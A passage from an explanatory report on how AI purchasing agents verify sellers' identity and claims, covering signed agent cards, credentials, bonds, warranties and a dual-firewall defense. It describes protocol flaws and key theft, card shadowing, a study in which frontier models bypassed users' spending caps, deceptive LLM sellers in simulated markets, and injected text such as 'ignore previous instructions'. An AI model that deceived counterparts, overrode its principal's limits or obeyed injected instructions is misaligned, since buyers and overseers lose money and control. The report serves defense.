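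Louck also built PCAT, a layer between agents and commerce services that verifies the directory's signatures, ties payment addresses to verified identities and rejects unknown callers. PCAT blocked the attacks tested in four of the five structural classes and passed 10,000 harmless requests without a false alarm. But 14 of the 33 flaws lie outside the traffic it inspects, including the forged sender names and the revoked tokens.

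Louck notified all three developers on July 6 and withheld the exploit code until October 4. Google's reward program for open-source vulnerabilities declined the AP2 reports because they fell into its lower tiers. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not replied when the study appeared, though a newer version of CoralOS had fixed one of its 11 flaws. CoralOS had been receptive to an earlier study by the same group. Its website carries an article about that study, *The Security Dichotomy in Agent Communication Protocols*, which appears under the names of Louck, Stulman and Dvir and calls rigorous security testing essential. The Russian security site SecurityLab covered the July findings in Antipov's *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* (2026), which said that agents can now make deals but do not ask for identification.

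### Signed agent cards

In the Agent2Agent protocol, the card that an agent publishes tells others where to send their messages. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes an attack called shadowing, in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. Version 1.0 of the protocol, which came out in March 2026, sets out exactly how to sign a card to prevent this:

1. The publisher puts the card's fields into a standard order and removes optional spaces, so that the same card always produces the same text.
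2. The publisher signs that text and attaches the signature, along with the name of the key and a web address where others can find its public half.
3. The client rebuilds the text from the card it received, fetches the public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the card, the check fails.

An encrypted web connection already lets a client check which server it has reached. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, a card's signature adds protection that lasts after the card leaves that connection, for example when a directory stores it and passes it on.

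But a shadowing attacker can sign the false card with its own key and link to its own key list, so the client has to know in advance which keys belong to the real seller. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes signed cards as a form of identity verification. Ghumare explains more accurately, in a guide the same foundation published two weeks later, that signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish identity, so the client must decide separately whether to trust the organization behind the key. Hu and Rong, who compared the trust models of several agent protocols, class the agent card as a claim that an agent makes about itself.

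The A2A protocol leaves much of this to its users. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, publishers may sign their agent cards and clients should verify any signature they find, but each client needs its own policy on which issuers to accept and what to do when a publisher revokes a key. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires servers to authenticate every request but lets whoever builds the server decide what each caller may do. Some publishers may also use signing keys that aren't secret. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a guide to automated checks on cards, includes a warning for cards whose declared signing key comes from the worked examples in published standards. The private halves of those keys are public, so anyone can sign with them.

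More than 150 organizations back the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and some run it in production. In its most detailed examples, Huawei's phone assistant passes tasks to apps such as WeChat. The platform's owner can decide which of those apps to trust, but a buyer looking for a new supplier has no such owner to rely on, and the protocol has no standard registry of agents.

### Identifiers and credentials

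A decentralized identifier is a string of text that leads to a document listing its owner's public keys. In the simplest kind, a company hosts the document on its own website, so a buyer that knows the seller's web domain can find the seller's keys. The owner can replace a stolen key by updating the document, without changing the identifier.

A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement by an issuer about a holder, which others can check without contacting the issuer. A trade registry might use one to certify that an identifier belongs to a manufacturer, and the manufacturer might use another to certify that an agent sells for it. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes that the checking agent first confirm that every issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers and then verify each signature.

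The protection depends on that list, because any seller can issue itself a credential that calls it a leading manufacturer. One flaw Louck found was that AP2's Python sample skipped the check if it could not find its file of trusted certificates, and so accepted mandates signed by anyone. Software that cannot find this file should refuse to start.

Deciding who belongs on the list is harder for agents than for websites. Browsers trust a small set of certificate authorities, which vouch for the owners of web domains. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for registering AI agents through a new kind of corporation, uses that system as a model but acknowledges that the infrastructure for checking an agent's credentials does not yet exist. Agents are also less permanent than websites or employees. A company may run 50 copies of its sales agent in the morning and replace them all by the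 afternoon. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that standards groups have mostly responded by treating agents as workloads (temporary running programs) and giving each one a certificate tied to its organization. Two agents can then verify each other without a person enrolling either one.

### Signed web requests and the card networks

A shopping agent that visits an ordinary online store may never exchange agent cards with it, but it can sign its web requests. With HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, the agent's operator signs chosen parts of each request, such as the site's address and the time, and the store checks the signature against the operator's public key. Someone who copies the request can't use it at another store, or at the same store once it has expired. Web Bot Auth uses these signatures to identify automated visitors.

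Card networks have built on these methods. *Pain Points and Open Problems*, a survey of agent payments, says that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses HTTP Message Signatures and Web Bot Auth, while Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents tokens based on those that already stand in for card numbers. The survey counts at least six overlapping payment protocols that appeared between April 2025 and January 2026 and differ on basic components. A payments working group at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, is trying to develop a common approach, according to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer.

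These schemes help a store decide whether to admit an agent and take its card. They are less useful for the 1,000-unit deal, because a company might pay the $90,000 by bank transfer, and a network that recognizes an agent as a legitimate shopper can't tell whether a manufacturer has authorized its sales agent to accept $90 a unit.

### From the seller's credential to a binding price

Suppose the buyer has never dealt with the seller, but trusts a trade registry that has issued a credential to the seller's company. A complete exchange could go like this:

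1. The company issues its sales agent a credential that names the agent's key, the part it sells, a maximum order of $150,000 and an expiry date.
2. The buyer's software finds the agent's listing, checks the web address against an approved list, fetches the card and verifies its signature.
3. The buyer sends a new random number, and the agent signs it together with the buyer's identifier. Because the number is new, a recording of an earlier session would not work.
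4. The buyer checks that the registry signed the company's credential and that the company signed the agent's. The agent's key now leads back to a company the registry has identified.
5. The buyer reads the limits in the agent's credential and asks the company's status service whether it has withdrawn the credential.
6. The agents bargain. They sign each offer together with the negotiation's number and the offer's place in the sequence, so neither can reuse an old one.
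7. When they reach $90, the buyer's software writes out the terms: the part, 1,000 units, $90 each, the delivery date and the payment account. Separate software at the seller's company checks these exact terms and signs them with the company's own key.
8. The buyer checks the credential's status again, in case the company withdrew it during the bargaining, and signs the same terms.

The company's signature shows that the agent may sell at $90. Writing the lowest permitted price in the agent's credential would be simpler, but the buyer would then learn the seller's $80 floor before making an offer. The buyer's credential can also reveal its limit, since a ceiling of $100,000 on an order for 1,000 units implies a limit of $100 per unit. Credentials should therefore state loose limits, and each company should check the exact price privately before it signs.

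The company's signature also covers the payment account, so a hijacked agent can't substitute another account. These checks take little computing, and Louck's software verified a signature in about 0.2 milliseconds on a laptop. Most of the effort goes into deciding which registries to trust and keeping the status service running. If the service goes down, the buyer must either delay the purchase or rely on authority that may have ended.

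### The MACH Alliance trial

The prototype that MACH Alliance described in August carries out most of this exchange. Its buyer runs three checks before messaging a supplier. The supplier's identifier must lead to a real key, an issuer the buyer trusts must have signed the supplier's credentials, and one of those credentials must show that the agent may bind its employer. Three suppliers passed, and RidgeLine failed.

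The prototype still needs its approved list of web addresses alongside these checks. MACH Alliance points out that a signature shows who wrote a message but not where its links lead, so even a properly identified supplier could list an unsafe address.

The group reports several limitations. It built the bargaining on a draft protocol, A2CN v0.2.0, marked as not for production. It tested its software only against a saved example of the protocol's messages, so it does not claim that the software would work with another organization's system. All the agents used the same type of connection, so the group did not test whether the prototype could handle other types.

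A larger gap is that the trial never tested a dishonest supplier with valid credentials. RidgeLine was the only supplier designed to be adversarial and also the only one with bad credentials, so the identity check removed it before bargaining began. In practice, many dishonest suppliers are registered companies with real employees and would pass all three checks.

### What a valid credential leaves open

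A credential can show that a company backs an offer, but not that the company is honest. If the seller lies about a safety test, its signature proves only that the seller made the claim. The buyer needs other evidence to check whether the claim is true.

Credentials are also weak evidence of competence. An authorized agent may run on a weak model that misreads the order or promises a delivery date the factory can't meet. *AgentDID* notes that credentials stay the same for long periods and so can't describe an agent's current condition. It proposes adding challenge tasks that the agent must complete correctly during the interaction. Such a task could reveal that a seller has replaced its agent's model with a cheaper one, but it is less likely to expose an agent that works normally until it receives a certain message.

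A credential also cannot show that an agent is still following its principal's wishes. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports on tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed users' policies and lifted their spending caps. A hijacked agent keeps its key, so its messages would pass every check in the exchange above until the company's own software examined the final terms.

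An attacker can also steal the key itself. CoralOS placed each agent's secret in a web address, and Louck recovered one from the system's logs within 138 milliseconds of the start of a session. The uAgents software stored private keys in an unencrypted file. Other agents cannot tell a thief who has the key from its owner. Companies can limit the damage by issuing keys that expire within hours and by not giving the agent the key that signs final terms, but they can revoke a stolen key only after they discover the theft.

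### Accountability and the price of being recognized

Verifying a seller's identity makes dishonesty riskier, though it can't prove honesty. A seller that has signed a false test result can't later deny sending it, and the buyer knows which company to sue. If credentials depend on company registration, a seller that the buyer has blocked can't return the next day under a new name. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that AP2's signed records can show what information each participant saw if a transaction is disputed, but they don't help a user whose agent bought something the user never approved.

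Some systems don't tie identity to company registration. ERC-8004, a protocol for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone register without permission. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents can use the protocol to judge unfamiliar counterparts. Open registration lets small sellers join without a gatekeeper's approval, but a seller with a bad record can register again unless registering costs more than the seller could gain by cheating.

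Being recognizable also has disadvantages for an honest company. A counterpart can link the company's negotiations and average out any random noise that the company's agent adds to its limit. A seller that sees a large manufacturer's name may open at $120 when it would have offered a stranger $105. Sellers that share their records can work out how much the buyer is purchasing and how urgently.

Selective disclosure can reduce how much an agent must reveal to prove who it is. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft extension to the Agent2Agent protocol, applies the method to agent cards. The issuer signs a scrambled fingerprint, called a hash, of each fact in the card. The agent then reveals only the facts it chooses, and the recipient checks them against the signed hashes. A buyer could show that it is a registered company with authority to place the order, but withhold its name until both sides agree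 on a price. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly gives an agent a partial identity in each domain where it operates, such as finance or supply chains. Together, these form its total identity, but a counterpart normally sees only one.

An agent that hides its name can still be tracked if it shows the same signature each time, so the buyer would need a new credential for each purchase. But a seller with unlimited new identities could pose as different companies and repeatedly probe the buyer's limit. A registry could solve both problems by giving each company one pseudonym per purchase. The buyer's agent would recognize a seller that came back to try again on the same order, but neither side could connect the other to negotiations over earlier purchases. The registry would know who was behind each pseudonym and could disclose it in a dispute, so both companies would have to trust it with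 a record of whom they had dealt with.

For the 1,000 parts, the secrecy would end no later than acceptance, since the seller needs a delivery address and the buyer needs to know whom to hold responsible for the goods. A pseudonym is worth the trouble mainly when a company seeks quotes from many unfamiliar suppliers, most of which will never win the order. With a regular supplier, the buyer gives up little by using its own name, because the supplier already has years of the buyer's orders to study.

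## Checking what a counterpart agent says

The seller in the 1,000-unit deal has now proved which company it is. Its agent writes that the parts passed a safety test, that they will last five years, and that another buyer has offered $95. Credentials show who made these claims but not whether they are true. The buyer can check the first claim before it pays and the second only long after delivery, and it will probably never learn whether the third is true.

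| When the buyer can check | Typical claims | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Before it commits | Company registration, a test certificate, stock in an independent warehouse | Ask the registry, laboratory or warehouse directly, and give the claim no weight until it answers |
| After delivery | Delivery date, quality, how long the part lasts | Make the seller lose money if the claim proves false |
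| Probably never | The seller's intentions, its lowest price, other bidders | Give the claim little weight, and judge the price against the buyer's own alternatives |

A buyer can sometimes make a claim easier to check. For example, a buyer cannot remotely inspect stock in the seller's building, but it can ask the seller to move the stock to an independent warehouse.

Silence can also be informative when sellers can hide evidence but not fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Suppose three equally common grades of a part are worth $100, $85 and $70 to the buyer, and a laboratory will confirm any seller's grade. Without a certificate, the buyer would assume a part is worth the average, $85, so sellers of the best grade show their certificates. The remaining parts are worth $77.50 on average, so sellers of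 the middle grade show theirs too, and the buyer can then infer that a part without a certificate is worth $70. This works only if certificates are cheap and the buyer's agent notices when one is missing.

### Why a longer explanation is not a check

A language model can explain a false claim as fluently and easily as a true one. This weakens the common test of asking a speaker to explain a doubtful claim and listening for hesitation or contradictions. A dishonest seller also learns from the question what the buyer doubts, and can use its answer to try again to persuade or instruct the buyer's agent.

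Questions are still useful when the answer gives the buyer something to check elsewhere, such as a laboratory's name and a certificate number.

### Unseen quality and costly signals

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how hidden quality can stop trade. In his model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only owners know the quality of their cars. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth 3p/4 to a buyer. That is less than the price, so nobody buys. Above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is still worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

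Lies about parts can have the same effect. Suppose sound parts are worth $100 to the buyer and faulty ones $70, and a share x of sellers pass off faulty parts as sound. A buyer that can't tell them apart will pay at most 100 − 30x dollars. If more than two-thirds of sellers lie, this maximum falls below $80, and an honest seller that won't accept less than $80 leaves the market. Akerlof counts this lost business as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

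Honest sellers can set themselves apart by doing something that would cost a dishonest seller more. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) illustrated this with two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer that cannot tell them apart. An amount of schooling y costs the less able group y and the more able group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers will not get y* of schooling if 2 − y* is below 1, and more able workers will if 2 − y*/2 is above 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. Schooling then identifies the more able workers, even though in this example it does not make them more productive.

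A warranty can help a buyer tell reliable parts sellers from unreliable ones. Suppose a seller promises to pay $100 for every part that fails within a year. The promise costs the seller $1 a unit if 1% of its parts fail and $20 if 20% fail. If the promise lets sellers charge $10 more a unit, the reliable seller gains $9 a unit and the unreliable one loses $10. A well-written product description costs both sellers the same, so it doesn't help the buyer choose between them.

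### When free talk carries information

Cheap talk is a claim that takes no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that it can still be informative if the listener's mistake would also hurt the speaker. In their example, a job applicant tells the employer the truth about her ability because she would be bored in an easy job if it is high and overwhelmed in a demanding one if it is low. If the demanding job paid so well that she wanted it either way, the employer could not learn her ability from what she said.

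A seller that says another buyer has offered $95 wants the buyer to believe it whether or not it is true. A seller that says its factory cannot finish before the 14th is more believable if the contract penalizes late delivery, because promising an earlier date it could not meet would cost it money.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Talk can be more informative when their interests are closer.

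Suppose the buyer asks how many spare parts it will need, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The seller knows the right number but would like the buyer to order 10 more. It does not want a much larger order, because the buyer would return the surplus. If the buyer believed exact numbers, the seller would always add 10, so the buyer can't rely on an exact number. But it can rely on the seller's answer if the only options are "30 or fewer", after which it orders 15, and "more than 30", after which it orders 65.

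If the right number is 20, the seller would like an order of 30. An order of 15 is closer to 30 than an order of 65 is, so the seller truthfully answers "30 or fewer". If the right number is 30, the seller would like an order of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. Both answers are then equally good for the seller, so the dividing line is 30. If the seller wanted the buyer to order 25 or more extra parts, the buyer could learn nothing from either answer.

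Prices can also remove a seller's reason to lie. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market in which experts diagnosed customers' problems and then sold them either a basic treatment, which cost 2 to provide, or a full one, which cost 6. An expert that charged 3 for the basic treatment and 7 for the full one earned 1 either way, so it had no reason to sell the wrong one. Customers should therefore have looked for equal margins, at least when the rules made experts charge for the treatment they gave.

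The customers, which ran on GPT-5.1 like the experts, looked mainly for low prices instead. Over 16 rounds, the charging rule worked no better than having no rules. Letting customers recognize experts from earlier rounds had small, inconsistent effects on honesty. In single-round markets, a liability rule that required experts to solve the customer's problem did get every customer to participate. But the simulation enforced this rule perfectly, which no court can do.

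### A bond that removes the gain from lying

A buyer can also make lying expensive. Suppose a false certificate earns the seller $10 a unit, and the buyer detects the lie a quarter of the time. The seller posts a bond, a sum that it forfeits if the buyer proves the lie. If g is the gain from lying, d the chance of detection and B the bond, the seller's expected gain from lying is

g − dB.

Here that is 10 − B/4, which is negative when the bond, B, is above $40 a unit. The bond needed rises quickly as detection becomes less likely.

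| Chance of detection | Bond must exceed, per unit | For 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $20 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 4 | $40 | $40,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $100 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $200 | $200,000 |

At a detection rate of 1 in 10, the bond is already larger than the $90 price of the part, so few sellers would post it. Better testing may then be cheaper. If a $3,000 test raised the detection rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, the seller's bond could be $80,000 smaller.

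These figures assume that the seller can't disappear. If the bond is only a promise to pay, and half of dishonest sellers vanish before the buyer can collect, the expected gain becomes 10 − B/8 and the bond must exceed $80. If they all vanish, no promise is large enough. If a third party holds the money until a lie would come to light, the minimum returns to $40. If a third of the lies that the buyer eventually detects come to light only after the bond is returned, the effective detection rate falls to 1 in 6 and the bond must exceed $60.

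Bonds also cost honest sellers money, because they tie up funds and inspectors make mistakes. If an inspector wrongly condemns 2% of good deliveries, an honest seller loses an average of 80 cents a unit with a $40 bond and $4 with a $200 bond. A buyer that receives forfeited bonds also has a reason to complain falsely, so someone else should judge the goods.

### Warranties, escrow, inspection and reputation

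Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk of poor quality to the seller, though only if the seller is still there to pay. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in the future.

Escrow protects the buyer against a seller that disappears. The seller gets its $90 a unit only after the goods pass inspection, so the payment acts as a bond. If the seller would lose all of it when caught, the $10 lie stops being profitable once the detection rate exceeds 1 in 9. A deposit paid directly to the seller has the opposite effect, because the seller gets money before anyone has checked anything.

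Inspecting deliveries raises the chance of detecting a bad one. If inspectors test a random quarter of deliveries and always recognize a bad one, they will catch an average of one in four bad deliveries. The seller must not be able to predict which deliveries the inspectors will test.

Reputation gives a seller a reason to be honest, because being caught in a lie can lose it future profits. Suppose the seller earns $10,000 on each honest order and would lose all future orders if the buyer caught it lying. Suppose also that a lie would gain it $10,000 now. With five more orders to come, the seller would be risking $50,000. If the buyer catches 1 lie in 4, the expected loss is $12,500, which is more than the lie would gain. With three more orders to come, the expected loss is only $7,500, so lying is more profitable. On the last order, the seller has no future profits to lose, so reputation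 gives the buyer no protection.

### Simulated markets with reputation and warranties

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation alone with reputation plus warranties that buyers could challenge. Each market had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, and lasted ten rounds. The researchers ran each version five times.

Sellers chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality, which lost the buyer $4. Buyers rated each purchase up or down.

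In the second version, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 warranty. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the seller forfeited the $8 if the claim was false. If p is the chance of a challenge, a seller who lied under a warranty earned 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 earned by being honest when p is above 1/4.

| Average per run | Reputation only | Reputation and warranties |
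|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of sales that were deceptive fell from about 13% to 3%. Penalties do not seem to explain the drop, because in both versions the published totals fit a profit of exactly $6 for the seller and a loss of $4 for the buyer on every deceptive sale, as if no challenge had ever succeeded. Either the dishonest sellers offered no warranty on those products, or the totals leave out the penalties.

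Sellers also had no financial reason to offer a warranty on a false claim, because buyers bought every product listed, whether or not it had a warranty. The GPT-4o sellers may have become more honest because their instructions described the penalty for lying. A seller seeking only profit would have kept making false claims without offering a warranty. Lei and colleagues show that honesty becomes the best strategy for sellers if buyers refuse to pay the high-quality price without a warranty and always challenge false claims. A purchasing agent could follow that rule.

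The test also put reputation at a disadvantage, because sellers never lost a sale over bad ratings. The paper reports inconsistent counts of deceptive listings in reputation-only markets, with 131.6 per run in one place and 45.8 in another.

The researchers then posted alarming business news to the sellers. After news of higher platform fees, deceptive sales averaged 7.4 per run with reputation alone and none with warranties. After news of a debt crisis, they averaged 9.6 with reputation alone and 1.0 with warranties. Warranties made little difference after news of a price war (9.8 against 8.0). All the averages with reputation alone were far below the 45.8 in the market without such news, so the experiment doesn't show that financial pressure makes sellers lie more.

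When the researchers asked sellers in the reputation-only markets to imagine that the current round was the last, all of them said they would switch to low quality. The question was hypothetical and had only two possible answers, but people have behaved similarly. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

### Sellers that return under new names

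*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, May 2026) reports a test of sellers that change their names to escape bad ratings. Twelve sellers and 12 buyers traded used cars for 50 rounds. One operator controlled up to nine of the sellers and described poor cars as better ones. When a seller's rating fell below 0.3 out of 1, the operator replaced that name with a new one rated 0.8. All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

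The operator took less than 5% of the market's revenue with three deceptive sellers and between 10% and 17% with nine. Bids fell from about ten per round to six, partly because buyers rejected suspicious listings and perhaps also because there were fewer honest sellers to buy from. The operator benefited from the generous starting rating. A platform could start new names at zero, but honest newcomers would then struggle to make a first sale.

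The researchers also told some buyers to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality, check it against the seller's rating, and look for patterns across listings. With six deceptive sellers and Gemini buyers, this cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30% and brought the buyers from heavy losses to roughly breaking even.

Training a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for the same job raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%, although the number of deceptive sellers also increased during training. The model still bought from deceptive sellers 11% of the time, and from honest ones only 17% to 33% of the time.

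These buyers judged whether a listing was plausible, but they could not ask anyone else whether it was true. A better test for purchasing agents would give them a registry and a laboratory to query, charge for each query and include some forged documents.

### Where automated checks fail

An automated check is only as reliable as its source. A seller can send a link to a fake registry that it runs, or a telephone number that its own agent answers. The buyer's software should find the real registry's address independently. It should also check where each source got its information, because three websites that repeat the seller's press release count as one source.

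Forged laboratory certificates are hard to detect by appearance, since software can copy the layout and signature exactly. The buyer should send the certificate number to the laboratory and compare the laboratory's record with the order. The part, batch and date must all match, because a seller can also attach a genuine certificate to the wrong goods.

Language models can write thousands of different fake reviews, like those in Magentic Marketplace, at almost no cost. A platform can make this more expensive by counting only reviews of paid orders. A seller could still buy its own parts under other names. If the platform charged a 5% commission, each fake review of a $90 part would cost the seller $4.50, which may be worth paying to win a $90,000 order.

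A signature doesn't make a statement true, and a seller could pay a laboratory to sign a false result. The buyer should therefore choose the laboratory, or hold it liable for its results. In a dispute, the buyer also has to show exactly what the seller claimed. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a test of how well online stores serve buying agents, points out that the agent's own record may be the only evidence of the terms it saw. The buyer should save each claim with the time it appeared, and get the seller to sign the important ones as part of the contract.

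A model that checks claims can be deceived, because it has to read the seller's documents. If the model is public, a seller can try forgeries on it until one passes. A second checker may not help much. If two checkers each miss 10% of forgeries independently, both miss only 1%, but two copies of one model may miss the same 10%. Where possible, ordinary software should compare the certificate number, part and batch with the laboratory's record, rather than relying on a model to judge whether the document looks convincing.

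## Restricting what agents can say to each other

Suppose the buyer's agent receives only a price, a quantity and a delivery date from the seller, each in its own field of a form. The seller can't order the agent to accept or claim that a director approved $99, because the form has no field for either statement. But the seller can still ask too high a price or give a false date.

Before language models, most automated negotiation systems restricted what agents could say to each other. Liu and colleagues point out that the older agents exchanged numbers, and that language models added arguments meant to persuade. A company can restore some or all of those limits.

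| Channel | What the seller can send | What ordinary software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | Any text, with an offer somewhere in it | Very little, because it must first find the offer |
| Free text beside structured offers | Any text, plus offers and acceptances in fixed fields | The terms of each offer, but not the persuasion around them |
| Structured offers alone | Only values that the fields allow | The form of the whole message, but not its truth |

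In free conversation, it can be hard to tell whether the agents have a deal. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods. In 30 free conversations between Llama 3.1 8B agents, the scoring program recorded three failures. Two were agreements that the program missed because the accepting agent had not written "ACCEPT" on a line of its own. In the third, an agent proposed a division and accepted it in the same message.

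When agents had to use fixed message formats, every negotiation ended in a deal. In completed deals, agents running on Llama 4 Scout captured 84% of the possible value, up from 76%, but the share barely changed with Llama 3.1 8B. Software that rejected rule-breaking messages made the results more consistent. Nobody attacked the agents, so the experiment shows only that agents can still reach agreement when their message format is restricted.

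Many systems combine free text with structured offers. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, agents used one tool to send messages and others to make and answer offers, so software could detect any deal that lost an agent money. But agents could still use the messages to persuade each other. The MACH Alliance prototype also has fixed moves for offering, countering, accepting and walking away, but a model still receives free text from suppliers.

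*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites an experiment in which tactics such as pretending to be desperate raised an agent's payoff by 20%. It proposes a framework for freight negotiation in which ordinary code calculates every number and the model only writes the words. A counterpart then can't change the price by persuading the model, though it may learn to predict what the code will do.

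Restricting agents to exchanging offers doesn't make a weak bargainer strong. The sellers in *LLM Rationalis?* that gave away their reservation prices did so even under this restriction. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued. A seller that opens at $140 can therefore still influence the buyer's agent through the price field alone.

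### The dual-firewall design

A buyer can't make every seller fill in its form. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025, since revised) describes a system that accepts ordinary text and converts it into fields. The system has two filters, called firewalls, one for incoming messages and one for the principal's private data.

An incoming message goes through three steps:

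1. A model called the converter reads the message and a fixed vocabulary of fields, and fills in the fields that apply. It doesn't see the earlier conversation.
2. Ordinary code checks the result. It drops fields that are not in the vocabulary, choices that are not on a field's list, and text where a number or date belongs.
3. The code replaces names with neutral labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the agent as "hotel_3". When the agent replies, the code puts the real name back.

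A counterpart can still manipulate the converter, because the converter is a model that reads the counterpart's text. But the code in step 2 checks everything the converter writes, so the agent still receives only permitted fields and values.

The second firewall sits between the principal's files and the agent. A model rewrites each record to keep only the detail the task needs. For a family trip, it describes a 45-year-old as "an adult", replaces a street address with "Paris area", and removes passport details.

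This second model receives only the record and a set of rules. It doesn't receive the counterpart's messages or even the agent's request for the record, which the counterpart may have influenced. A filter on the agent's replies would be easier to manipulate if it had to read the conversation.

### Learning the fields and the rules

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write the vocabulary and the privacy rules from records of earlier conversations. They did this separately for travel, real estate and insurance, the three domains of the ConVerse benchmark, using two of the four invented users in each.

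The vocabulary came only from harmless conversations, because attack records might have added fields that no honest counterpart needs, such as a user's full medical history. The privacy rules came from comparing harmless conversations with attacks, because the model had to learn where acceptable disclosure ends. The vocabularies had between 112 and 217 fields, and the rules were 54 to 203 lines long.

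The rules also worked for users whose conversations had not contributed to them. In travel planning with GPT-5, 9.1% of privacy attacks succeeded against these users, compared with 6.4% against the others. In a small further test with only a quarter of the training conversations, neither kind of attack succeeded more than 8.3% of the time.

A company could use a model to derive its own vocabulary from past negotiations, but some of those may contain manipulation that nobody noticed. If sellers have often asked about the buyer's budget, the model may add a required budget field to purchases. A person should therefore review every field that would hold information from the buyer.

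### One seller's message as fields

Suppose the seller in the 1,000-unit deal sends a message containing everything in the left column below. The buyer's vocabulary has fields for the seller's name, price, quantity, delivery date, expiry time and test status.

| What the seller writes | What the buyer's agent receives |
|---|---|
| The company's name, with a boast attached | Seller: seller_1 |
| $99 a unit for 1,000 units | Price: 99; quantity: 1,000 |
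| Delivery on the 14th | Delivery date: the 14th |
| The offer ends at 3 p.m. | Expiry time: 15:00 |
| The parts passed a safety test | Test passed, according to seller: yes |
| Another buyer has offered $98 | Nothing |
| The buyer's finance director has approved $99 | Nothing |
| An instruction to reply with the buyer's maximum price | Nothing |
| A handling fee of $12 a unit | Nothing |

The conversion removes the rival buyer, the false approval and the instruction. It keeps the high price, the deadline and the test result, any of which may be misleading.

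The handling fee also disappears, and this is the most dangerous change. The agent sees a price of $99 and expects to gain $1,000. If the buyer has to pay the fee, the real price is $111 and the buyer loses $11,000.

The buyer can guard against this by writing out the final terms itself, with a total price that includes every charge, for the seller to sign or refuse. The converter could also set an "other terms" field when it finds something it can't place, and the software could then send the original message to a person. A manipulated converter might leave that field blank, so the buyer still needs the signed total.

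### Results on the ConVerse attacks

The researchers ran the benchmark's 864 attacks with and without the firewalls. The table gives averages over the three domains.

| Assistant's model | Privacy attacks that succeeded, before and after | Security attacks that succeeded, before and after | Share of the plan completed during privacy attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7%, 10.2% | 60.4%, 3.4% | 96.6%, 91.5% |
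| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9%, 16.8% | 10.7%, 4.2% | 96.3%, 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9%, 10.2% | 23.9%, 1.0% | 82.8%, 92.9% |

The quality ratings of the finished plans rose slightly for all three models. The researchers think the firewalls helped by removing distractions. However, GPT-5 completed less of its plans during privacy attacks with the firewalls in place.

They also tested each firewall separately, using GPT-5 in travel planning.

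| Protection | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data firewall only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Message firewall only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The message firewall prevented more leaks than the data firewall, probably because it kept improper questions from reaching the agent. The data firewall also stopped some security attacks, many of which depended on first obtaining private facts. The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is only about two attacks, so it may be due to chance.

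Reducing detail worked much better than blocking whole records. The researchers adapted an earlier defense that checks whether each item is relevant to the task, then passes it in full or withholds it. Privacy attacks on two of the travelers succeeded 67.3% of the time with that defense, compared with 5.5% with both firewalls. A traveler's address is relevant to a trip, so the earlier defense passes the street and house number when the city would be enough.

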